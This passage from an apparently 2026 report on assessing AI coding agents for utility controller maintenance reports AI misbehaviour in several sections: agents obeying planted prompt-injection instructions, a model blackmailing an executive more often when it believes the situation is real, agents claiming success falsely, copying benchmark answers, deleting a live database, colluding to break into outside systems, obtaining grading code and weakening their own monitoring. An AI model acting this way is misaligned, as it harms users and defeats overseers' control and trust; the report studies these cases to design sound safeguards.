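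| SWE-Maintain, by Pan and colleagues | 100 sequences of three changes | All three changes work and break nothing earlier | 24% (OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna) |

These results are not comparable with one another. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, reports 45.5% as the model's average score, not the share of tasks it completed. Real-SWE has so few tasks that one unusual task could move a score by ten points. Pan and colleagues used two models that were not among the strongest available.

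The SWE-CoWork result is the most instructive for a utility. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but finished fewer than 8% of the assignments, so much of their work was partly correct, which is of little use in a plant. If an agent did most of the job by patching the chlorine controller's library but missed the timeout, the pump would still stop whenever a reading arrived late.

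### Security patches, embedded C and controller code

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' automated systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and patched 43 of those. The contest showed that software could find and repair flaws without human help, at least when the flaws were planted. Within a year Project Glasswing was finding thousands of real flaws, and tests such as FrontierCode measured both whether a security patch worked and whether maintainers would accept it.

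Evidence about embedded code is much thinner. In 2025, Umer compared ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot and found that none of them produced code complying with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems, unless told to. In *Generation and Verification* (2026), Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts maker AUMOVIO gave three models the requirements, the design diagrams and a set of rules inspired by such standards. The models then wrote 822 functions that AUMOVIO's engineers had already written for production vehicles, and a pattern checker counted the violations in both versions.

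In C, the best model averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules per function, compared with 2.45 for the engineers. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the generated code was better. The models inserted a safety check wherever a rule mentioned one. Engineers often omit a check because another part of the program has already made it, which a pattern checker cannot detect. Redundant checks can do harm in a small controller because they take up space and make timing harder to predict. In C++, where more of the rules concern a company's own conventions, the engineers averaged 0.84 violations and the best model 1.25. The team did not report whether any of the generated functions compiled or worked.

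Nine AUMOVIO developers also used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. They could run its checker directly, without waiting for the agent to decide a check was needed, and more of them named it as their most-used tool than any other. Only one of the nine said the output always conformed to the rules. The survey was small and its respondents were volunteers, but their caution fits what the researchers found about the scores.

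For industrial controllers, the clearest figures that Zinovyeva and colleagues cite come from LLM4PLC, a 2024 system. Extra training and repeated verification raised its success rate from 47% to 72%, and experts' ratings of its code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Those models are now old, and the system wrote new programs rather than changing existing ones. The widely used benchmarks don't test maintenance of industrial controllers either. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, that benchmark's 731 public tasks are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, so a vendor's score on it is weak evidence of how well an agent would maintain a fifteen-year-old pump controller.

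### One change after another

Maintenance continues for years, so an agent will often work on code that it changed earlier. Pan and colleagues measured how this affects performance by running each later task twice, once from the original developers' code and once from the agent's own. Agents completed the task with all earlier tests still passing in 33.6% of cases when they started from the developers' code and in 19.6% when they started from their own.

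Nearly all of that loss came from the agent's earlier mistakes. In two-thirds of cases, its previous work had left at least one earlier test failing. The agent could not see these tests, so it did not know that anything was wrong. Only 1.9% of the jobs that began this way ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent split some text incorrectly in its first change and reused the faulty logic in its second.

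When the agent's earlier code passed every test, the agent did the next job about as well as when it started from the developers' code. This suggests that agents' code is not inherently harder to maintain, at least for other agents. The utility can keep a growing set of tests that the agent never sees, run all of them after each change, and refuse to start the next job until they pass. The study covers only short sequences of small changes, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, so problems that build up over years could still appear.

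### Why passing the tests overstates quality

Tests check only what their writers anticipated, so a patch can pass them and still be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, and confirmed each one by running an example on which it failed. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gives a typical example of what tests overlook. A contributor to Pydantic, a Python library, added a working feature by changing an interface that other programs relied on. A reviewer objected and suggested a way to avoid the change. In the waterworks, an agent might rename the signal that reports a pump trip to the control room. The pump would still stop correctly in every test, but the trip would not appear on the operators' screen.

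For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those, which shows how much such judgments vary. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some rejections concerned style, but in others the patch broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest model dated from late 2025. Current agents may do better, but test scores alone are not enough to establish whether they do.

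Scores can also be too high because benchmark tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the repair in training. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gave this as one reason for abandoning the best-known benchmark, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests accepted a patch only if it used the same names as the original repair, which the agent could not have worked out. Broken tasks normally lower scores, but they give an advantage to a model that has memorised the repair.

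Agents may also look for the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied repairs from the projects' own change histories. The copied patches passed because they were correct, but they did not show how the models would handle a fault that nobody had fixed yet.

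An agent's report of its work is no substitute for a test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted its work as finished in every trial but had solved the problem in 44% of them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran rejected patches that agents had said would make programs faster, and most of the claimed improvements did not appear.

### Finished jobs with unsafe steps

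An agent can produce a correct patch and still do something dangerous during the run. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 328 cases based on ordinary office tasks. Each case contained one malicious instruction, planted in a place such as an uploaded file, a web page, the agent's stored memory or an add-on skill (a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load). The researchers defined unsafe actions in advance, such as leaking data or deleting files, then ran every case on 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a total of 6,560 runs.

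The agents completed the task in 93.7% of runs, triggered an unsafe signal in 68%, and did both in 66.22%. Every case contained an attack, the researchers added no defences, and even a failed attempt at a forbidden action counted as unsafe, so the last figure isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary jobs. The tasks also weren't code maintenance. But the result does show that a good final product is very little evidence of how the agent behaved while producing it. In 818 of the unsafe runs, the researchers found no sign of the problem in the delivered result, and 810 of those runs completed the task. An engineer who reviewed only the delivered result would have approved many of them.

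No harness was safest with every model, so a safety result for a model in one harness may not hold in another. Attack success also varied by route: covertly embedded instructions succeeded 98.7% of the time in an add-on skill but 46.5% of the time through an outside tool service, counting only runs in which the agent encountered or acted on the attack. A vendor that has tested its agent only against malicious web pages has little evidence about how the agent handles malicious add-ons.

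An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. If it ignores a hidden instruction in a security bulletin, it may have recognised the attack, or it may have failed to read the bulletin. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) addresses this by pairing each risky task with a matching task that the agent can complete safely. If the agent completes the safe task correctly and avoids harm in the risky one, its restraint is better evidence that it is safe. The benchmark still does not show whether the agent reasoned about safety or refused automatically.

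### Models that notice they are in a test

The six-agency guidance warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though less well than people.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives an example of how much a model's behavior can differ when it believes it is being tested. In a fictional company, the model Claude Opus 4 managed the email, learned that an executive planned to replace it, and had the means to blackmail him. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was being tested, and in 55.1% of those in which it said the situation was real. The model is now old, and the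 scenario is very different from pump maintenance. The runs could also have differed in other ways, so the belief may not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap this large is a reason to make a trial look like ordinary work.

To make the trial look like ordinary work, the utility would use its usual job tickets, account names and file layouts, and keep words such as "test" and "trial" out of anything the agent can read. After the purchase, it can compare the agent's logs from real jobs with those from the trial. If the agent asked about unclear requirements in the trial but stopped doing so in service, the trial result no longer reflects how it behaves.

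### One success or consistent success

A vendor's demonstration shows that an agent can do a job, but a plant operator needs to know that it will do the job every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 99.99%, but the chance that all four succeed is only 66%. The first figure is appropriate when an engineer picks the best of four drafts, and the second is closer to the case where the agent installs its own work.

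*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 18 models could answer 544 questions that people find easy, and how consistently they did so. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and for every group of related questions they succeeded at least once in four tries. When success had to be consistent across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%, so these models sometimes failed questions they were able to answer.

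The size of that gap will differ for coding agents, since the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong and used no tools or agents. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is relevant to software maintenance because a plant's records consist largely of drawings, and so do ladder-logic programs. An agent that misreads one contact in a diagram could produce a well-written patch that implements the wrong rule.

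Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails consistently on a few jobs or occasionally on many. Two agents might each attempt 40 jobs five times and succeed in 180 of the 200 runs, a 90% success rate. The first gets 36 jobs right every time and four wrong every time, so the utility can find out what those four have in common and keep such jobs for its engineers. The second gets 20 jobs right every time and fails once in five on each of the remaining 20. No rule about job types will make the second agent safe, so somebody has to check everything it does.

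### An acceptance trial for the utility

The best evidence available to the utility is a trial on its own code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar trial, in which the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that led its general index of AI ability.

A reasonable trial for the chlorine controller and similar equipment could have five parts:

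| Part | Suggested size | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Past defects | 30 jobs | Engineers restore old code to its state before a known repair |
| Seeded faults | 10 jobs | Engineers plant new faults, whose repairs cannot have leaked |
| Defective requests | 5 jobs | The report omits a necessary fact or asks for something unsafe |
| Sequences | 5 chains of four changes | The agent builds on its own earlier work |
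| Hostile inputs | 20 attacks, each with a harmless twin | Instructions hidden in bulletins, code comments, add-ons and stored notes |

Running each test five times makes 525 runs, which an isolated test rig could complete in a few weeks if each took about an hour. These sizes are only a starting point. A small waterworks may not have 30 recorded defects, but several utilities with the same controllers could pool theirs.

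Before the trial, the engineers should remove the change history and any later version of the code from each job, so that the agent cannot look up the repair. The vendor should not see the jobs beforehand. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the trial will reveal the jobs to the vendor, so the utility should keep about a third of them back to test the next version of the agent. The agent must be set up exactly as the utility intends to use it.

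**Writing the hidden tests.** Somebody who knows the plant should write the hidden tests from the requirements and store them where the agent cannot access them. The tests should check behaviour, such as whether the pump stops, without requiring particular names or a particular design. The engineers should then run the tests on patches they know are wrong, such as one that omits the sensor-fault condition and one that sets the timeout to 300 seconds, and strengthen the tests if any of these patches pass.

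Reviewers will find more such patches during the trial. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes a way to turn each one into a new test. The researchers kept a test only if it rejected the wrong patch and accepted both the original repair and every other passing patch they had not shown to be wrong. Their tests caught 264 of the 484 wrong patches, so the method improves a test suite but still leaves gaps.

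Passing the tests should only qualify a patch for review. Engineers who don't know who or what wrote the patch then decide whether they would install it, and record whether any objection concerns safety, function or style. Someone else checks the logs for forbidden actions, including failed attempts. If a request is defective, the agent should ask a question or refuse, and it fails if it confidently returns a patch.

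The utility's engineers should do a random sample of the agent's jobs, with the same information and the same chance to revise their work after comments. A 60% acceptance rate for the agent's patches is hard to interpret without this comparison, because reviewers might accept only 68% of their colleagues' work, as METR's maintainers did. The comparison should also record how long people spend on each job, because an agent saves no time if its patches take longer to check than engineers would take to write them.

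The utility should write down the pass marks before the first run, since it will be tempting to excuse failures afterwards. If an agent only drafts patches, the utility could require that reviewers accept its patches nearly as often as the engineers'. An agent that installs patches should be judged on its worst results. If even one run disables a trip and passes every automatic check, the utility should refuse to let the agent install patches unsupervised, whatever its average result.

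### What the trial cannot show

A few hundred runs are far too few to show that dangerous mistakes are as rare as 1 in 1,000. The tests also favour the agent because they use past defects, which somebody has already noticed, understood and repaired. They cannot include a fault that has been in the controller for ten years without anyone suspecting it, and such a fault is probably harder to deal with.

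The utility's misunderstandings also carry over into the trial. If the utility wrongly believes that the 30-second timeout is safe, a bench test on a spare controller won't reveal the mistake, because the controller isn't connected to a water main.

The utility's 20 attacks are fixed in advance, as were those of Zhou and colleagues, so an agent that resists all 20 has met only a minimum standard and still needs limits on its access.

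The trial measures reviewers when they are most alert, because they know that some of the patches are wrong and that colleagues will compare their decisions. Two years later, after several hundred good patches, the same engineers may approve the next one in a minute. The utility can test for this by occasionally adding a known bad patch to the normal review queue, with a block that prevents anyone from installing it.

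## Records from real use and incident reports

Records from real use cover far more work than a trial, which lasts a few weeks and covers jobs that the utility chose. They also include problems that nobody thought to test. Safety standards have long accepted such records as evidence, but only under conditions that an agent's record will seldom meet.

### When a past record counts

In aviation, such a record is called service history. The *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the FAA, explains the rules under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The software must have run for an unbroken period in a known environment while somebody recorded its failures. The credit it earns depends on version control, the quality of problem reporting, the software's stability, the similarity of the old and new environments, the actual error rate, and the effect of any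 modifications.

Companies can still use service history under DO-178C, but they rarely do. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, list questions for deciding whether a record qualifies. Most sequences of answers lead the company to discard the record, often because nobody collected the data in enough detail. Even a good record can satisfy only some of the standard's objectives. There is also no agreed minimum length for a record. A committee working on ground systems considered setting one for each level of criticality, but its members could not agree.

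IEC 61508 has a similar route, called "proven in use". The item must have a narrow, clearly specified function. The evidence must come from a specific version, used in conditions close to the new ones, and must show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the required safety integrity level. The evidence also depends on people having detected and reported the failures that occurred.

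These rules are meant for software in operation, such as the chlorine controller's program. Any patch to that program interrupts its record of use. The rules are also a fair test of the record a vendor offers for its agent.

| Condition | What it means for an agent | Can a typical record meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| One identified version | The same model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory throughout | Only if the vendor freezes them all |
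| Similar environment | The same kind of code, equipment and task | Rarely, since most records come from web and business software |
| Reliable problem reporting | Somebody finds and records the faulty changes, including those that surface late | Rarely, without an independent check of each change |
| Stability | Few updates and few new kinds of fault | Not if the vendor replaces the model every couple of months |
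| Known error rate | A count of all jobs, as well as failures | Only if the vendor or customer logs every job |
| Assessed modifications | An analysis of which evidence survives an update | No, because nobody can reliably say which behaviours a new model keeps |

A frozen model would meet the first condition but not the second. Aviation has a rule like the second for development processes. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a company can reuse an older process only if it has already used that process for certified software at the same level or a higher one. By that logic, thousands of good patches to a billing system are weak support for letting an agent patch a chlorine trip.

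### What happened when developers used agents

The longest detailed record comes from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. Developers whose AI use had not changed served as a control for company-wide trends.

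Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. In the researchers' main estimate, AI accounts for a 46% increase and company-wide trends explain the rest. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

That is encouraging, but the number of reversals can grow even when their share of all changes doesn't. At the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversals. If a team used to make 100 changes and reverse 2, it would now make 180 and reverse 2.8. The team would reverse a smaller percentage of its changes but make more bad ones, and each bad change could stop a pump in a plant.

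The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human review, more faults may go unnoticed, so a steady reversal rate does not prove that quality held up. He and colleagues treat it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

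Human review has also become less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In the open-source sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

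Reversals reveal little about what happens while an agent is working. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 logged sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118:

- 90.5% cost the developer only effort or trust.
- 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse.
- 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

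The most common complaint was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction, which appeared in 38% of episodes. In 23%, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Problems became less frequent over time, but these two kinds made up a growing share of the problems that remained.

The eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about 1 in 1,900, are not a failure rate, because the method could only detect problems that a developer noticed and complained about. The model's severity labels also matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample, and the sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs.

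In the minority of episodes where the log shows a resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected in 91%, and noticed its own mistake in 3%. This is the more important result for a utility, because nobody is there to object when an agent installs patches at night. Damage also spread further when developers worked from a command line, where they tend to delegate larger jobs. There, 7.8% of the damaging episodes affected outside systems, compared with 1.6% in code editors.

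### Output and unaided success

Vendors may cite the amount of code an agent produces as evidence that it works. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI tools saved 180% more changes but released only 30% more versions of their software. More new apps appeared in online stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

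Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as review. Their data exclude software that companies write for themselves, and they could measure quality only indirectly. A utility should expect a similar bottleneck, because even if an agent triples the number of draft patches, the utility has no more engineers to check them and no more low-demand nights to install them.

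OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers handing over more suitable tasks, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out.

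Success rates for each type of work are more useful to a buyer than an overall average. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. A vendor whose customers mostly delegate easy tasks can therefore report a high overall rate. The utility should ask for the success rate on changes to control logic, and how many such changes that rate is based on.

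### How far this is from a pump controller

Most of these studies cover software whose users notice faults quickly. If a change breaks the reply button in a customer-support program, customers complain within the hour and an engineer restores the old version. The chlorine trip does nothing on most days, so a fault in it can stay hidden. Suppose the sensor fails once every five years on average and an agent removes the sensor-fault condition from the trip. The sensor has about an 82% chance of working through the next year, and if it does, the change will appear in the field record as a success.

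The effect of AI may also depend on the age of the code. In the customer-support company, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The older repositories also used older technology, so age may not be the cause. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) argues that comparisons of agents' results across repositories must account for the repository itself. For example, a fifteen-year-old controller program in ladder logic differs from a modern web service in most of the ways that might affect an agent's results.

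Little has been published about agents maintaining critical code. There appears to be no published account of an agent maintaining a utility controller, airborne software or a government's critical legacy system for months, with counts of both changes and faults. The nearest examples are the security software that Philipp's agents wrote for secunet and the two-week trial by nine developers at AUMOVIO. Both accounts cover writing code but not how the code performed in service. A public-sector study that He and colleagues cite measured productivity and found no significant change.

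Agents may still be working on such code, since contractors and power companies often don't have to mention them in change records. OpenAI and Anthropic only began offering models to utilities this year, so better records may follow. For now, a buyer should ask the vendor to name customers with similar equipment, then talk to those customers' engineers without the vendor present.

### Incidents and the requirements they suggest

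In July 2025, a Replit coding agent that software investor Jason Lemkin was using to build an application deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which a single failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data, and notes that a warning in an agent's instructions does not remove its ability to delete data.

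The most serious cases of 2026 happened while AI companies were testing their agents' hacking skills. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one such test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code.

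Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no evidence that they had tried to hide their actions.

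OpenAI described a case closer to ordinary maintenance in an incident report on 20 October. Two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

| Incident | Requirement that would have mattered | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes live data | No standing access to live systems, and a recovery copy that the agent cannot reach | The old controller program is on a separate machine, and staff have practised restoring it |
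| Agents in a test communicate and break out | Isolation that somebody has tried to breach, between agents as well as from the internet | An engineer tries to reach the plant from the trial machine before the agent starts |
| Agents obtain grading code | Tests and results stored beyond the agent's reach | The hidden trip tests run on another computer |
| Models treat real systems as simulated | A check of all connections before each run, and an automatic stop at any unlisted address | The firewall ends the run if the agent contacts a device outside the job |
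| Agents weaken their own monitoring | A different owner and different credentials for every monitor | The agent cannot edit the script that compares the old and new programs |

The hacking tests told agents to attack systems, so they are poor evidence of how often a maintenance agent would break into one. But a utility running its own trial could make the same configuration mistake, for instance by putting the spare controller on the same network as the real one. The Anthropic cases are also another reason not to tell an agent that a trial is a simulation, since it may then take less care with anything real it finds.

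### Harm from slow and hurried patching

The present system also causes harm, because people sometimes patch too late or too fast. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. Many hospitals in England had not installed it, and NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

The emergency over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, was milder. On 21 October 2026 its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that news of the flaws leaked early and that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their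 sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

Much of the visible cost therefore came from precautions. By then the fix already existed, and site owners had to test and install it quickly on their own systems, so an agent that only writes patches would not have helped much.

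*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on American water systems in August. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in such plants. Some towns saw changes in water pressure and issued precautionary boil-water advisories. Around the same time, a British power plant reportedly shut down for four days after a break-in. Key details of that case are not public, so it is too early to say whether faster patching would have prevented it. Siemens Energy, a supplier to the power industry, says in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover.

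Rushing to close security holes can also interrupt a service that has not been attacked. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the FAA grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. However, the US director of national intelligence attributed one of them, the National Security Agency's, to the patching of flaws that AI had found.

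In principle, a utility can compare the risk of delaying a patch with the risk that an agent introduces a fault. Suppose attackers have a 1 in 2,000 chance each day of exploiting the unpatched chlorine controller. If an agent helps cut the delay from 60 days to 29, the chance of a successful attack during the delay falls from 2.96% to 1.44%. The agent is worth using only if it adds less than about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of an equally harmful fault. Nobody has published good estimates of either risk for real controllers.

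### The missing denominator

Incident reports can be used to count failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of jobs in which the failure could have happened, which vendors rarely publish. Suppose one vendor discloses ten incidents in a million changes and another discloses two in 10,000. The second vendor reports fewer incidents, but its agent fails 20 times as often. A vendor that reports no incidents may have a reliable agent, very few customers or poor monitoring.

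California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes. Without the number of test runs, the escape rate is unknown.

There are also counts of agents' work, but no matching counts of faults. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports 16.46 million saved changes credited to AI tools in public code in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. If incidents had increased tenfold over the same period, the rate per change would have roughly halved, even though the news would have seemed far worse. That comparison would be valid only if people were as likely to notice and report incidents as they had been a year earlier.

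Utilities do not usually publish how often their own engineers install faulty changes either, so public records cannot show whether agents or people are safer at this work.

To be useful as service history, an agent's record would need to include, for every job:

- the exact version of the agent, including its instructions and permissions
- the type of change and the integrity level of the software
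- the outcome, including jobs that the agent abandoned or that a person took over
- the result of an independent check
- how long the change has been in service, and whether the function it affects has had to act

The last item would keep an untested trip from counting as a success. With such a record, the utility could at least calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of clean changes.

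Incident reports are still useful when the total number of uses is unknown, because one case shows that a failure is possible. The utility can recreate many of these failures in its own trial. For example, it can put a fake password for the live controller in a file that the agent will read, and see whether the agent tries to use it.

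## Combining the evidence in an assurance case and a contract

A utility can have a hazard study, a proof, trial results and months of logs, and still not know whether together they justify changing the chlorine controller. An assurance case sets out the argument from that evidence to a decision. A contract gives the utility the right to keep collecting evidence after it has paid.

### Building the case

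Whoever writes the case starts with a top claim, here that the utility can install the patch without unacceptable danger to the people who drink the water. They break it into the smaller claims that must be true for it to hold, and keep breaking those down until a reviewer can check each one directly. Engineers often draw the result as linked boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format for such arguments, but a table is enough for a small change.

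| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new library rejects forged readings | The researcher's attack fails on a spare controller | Real attackers would forge messages in a similar way | The library may have other flaws |
| The trip rule changes only as approved | A proof that compares the old and new programs | The compiler preserves what the proof established | Nobody has proved the compiler correct |
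| Twenty more seconds of dosing is harmless here | The hazard study | Water keeps flowing through the main at the rate in the study | Flow may be lower at night |
| The controller runs the program that staff checked | Matching checksums | Nobody has altered the program that compares them | Few people have access, but some do |
| Staff can restore the old program quickly | A timed rehearsal | The old program still suits the plant | The night shift has never done it |

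The argument is the reason for thinking that these claims together establish the top one. A reviewer can challenge it without disputing any of the evidence, for example by pointing out that operators must still see a trip on their screens and that none of the five claims covers this.

The utility can act on a doubt written in the doubts column, for example by measuring the night flow for a week. Authors are often tempted to leave the column blank, but a blank cell could mean either that there is no doubt or that nobody looked for one.

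### Evidence that works only in combination

Some claims need several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose the utility wants to show that no program with a shortened trip rule can reach the controller. It has a script that detects a shortened rule, and a lock that stops anyone from loading a program the script has rejected. The utility needs evidence that both work, because the agent could load a rejected program if there were no lock, and the lock would let a bad program through if the script didn't detect the fault.

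Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, turns this into a problem in logic. Each change has obligations, R, which are the properties that must hold afterwards. Each piece of evidence establishes some obligations directly, and rules such as "a and b together give c" establish others. For a set of evidence S, the closure Cn(S) is everything that follows from S when one applies the rules until nothing new appears. The evidence is sufficient if the closure contains every obligation:

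R ⊆ Cn(S)

Goswami calls the cheapest sufficient set an assurance envelope. The method also shows when no available set is sufficient, which is more useful to a buyer than a long list of passed checks.

Goswami compared this method with a simplified one that treated each piece of evidence as enough by itself. In 135 of 267 evaluations, the simplified method reported support that did not exist. These were exactly the evaluations that depended on a rule for combining evidence, and the simplified method was bound to fail on them because it did not apply such rules. The figure doesn't show how often real assurance cases go wrong, because Goswami generated the evaluations artificially.

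The examples from real software were tiny. In one, agents had built a version of the video game Pong, and somebody added a requirement that at least half of the ball's speed be horizontal. The game still passed its 21 old tests, but the horizontal share of the ball's speed was only 0.481. The old evidence was still valid, but it did not cover the new requirement. The utility would have the same problem if it reran only the chlorine controller's old tests after changing the timeout.

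Goswami wrote the obligations and rules by hand and did not test whether the selected evidence improves agents' work. For a utility, listing the obligations is the hardest part, and the method does not check the list it is given. A utility should keep more evidence than the minimum sufficient set, because if a proof tool has a bug, a test that seemed redundant may be the only way to catch a fault the tool missed.

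### A gate before the change

Evidence can be sufficient but apply to the wrong program. Suppose engineers test and approve the patched program on Monday. On Tuesday the agent recompiles it with a newer compiler, which produces slightly different machine code, and on Wednesday a technician prepares to load the new version into the controller. The test reports are genuine and every test passed, but nobody has tested this version.

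Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a gate that would stop this. Evidence counts towards a step, such as merging code or loading a program, only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is complete and supports the particular claim.
- It refers to the exact program, which the gate identifies by a digest, a number calculated from the program's contents.
- It meets the rules in force, which nobody may relax after a check has failed.
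- It comes from a checker independent enough for the risk.
- No other result contradicts it, so one pass cannot cancel a failure.

The gate also limits what each source of evidence can establish. A unit test cannot show that a person approved the change, and an AI review cannot count as a review by another organisation. The gate records its decision in a receipt, then checks the digest and the approval again just before the technician loads the program. In the example, the gate would block the load because Tuesday's digest would not match Monday's.

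Managers can still make exceptions, but the receipt then records a waiver instead of a pass. Deferring a problem does not let the change proceed.

Koch grades independence in five classes. An agent that checks its own work in the same session has none. The four higher classes, in ascending order, are a fresh session, a separate reviewer with protected tests, an authenticated reviewer who cannot alter the work or the criteria, and a separate qualified person or organisation. A second AI session does not reach the top two classes merely by using another model. The utility can set a different minimum for each claim, so it might accept a fresh session for the display code but require another engineer for the trip rule.

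The proposal is untested in practice. Koch, its only author, has published software that encodes the rules, and tests for it, but has not shown that the gate works with a live coding agent or reduces faults. A field study is still only planned. The gate would also let through a perfectly documented patch based on a wrong requirement, because Koch leaves such errors to other controls.

The most useful part for maintenance is the treatment of out-of-date evidence. Each item of evidence lists what it depends on, and somebody has to review the item when any of those things changes. For the chlorine controller, this might work as follows.

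| What changes | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still stands |
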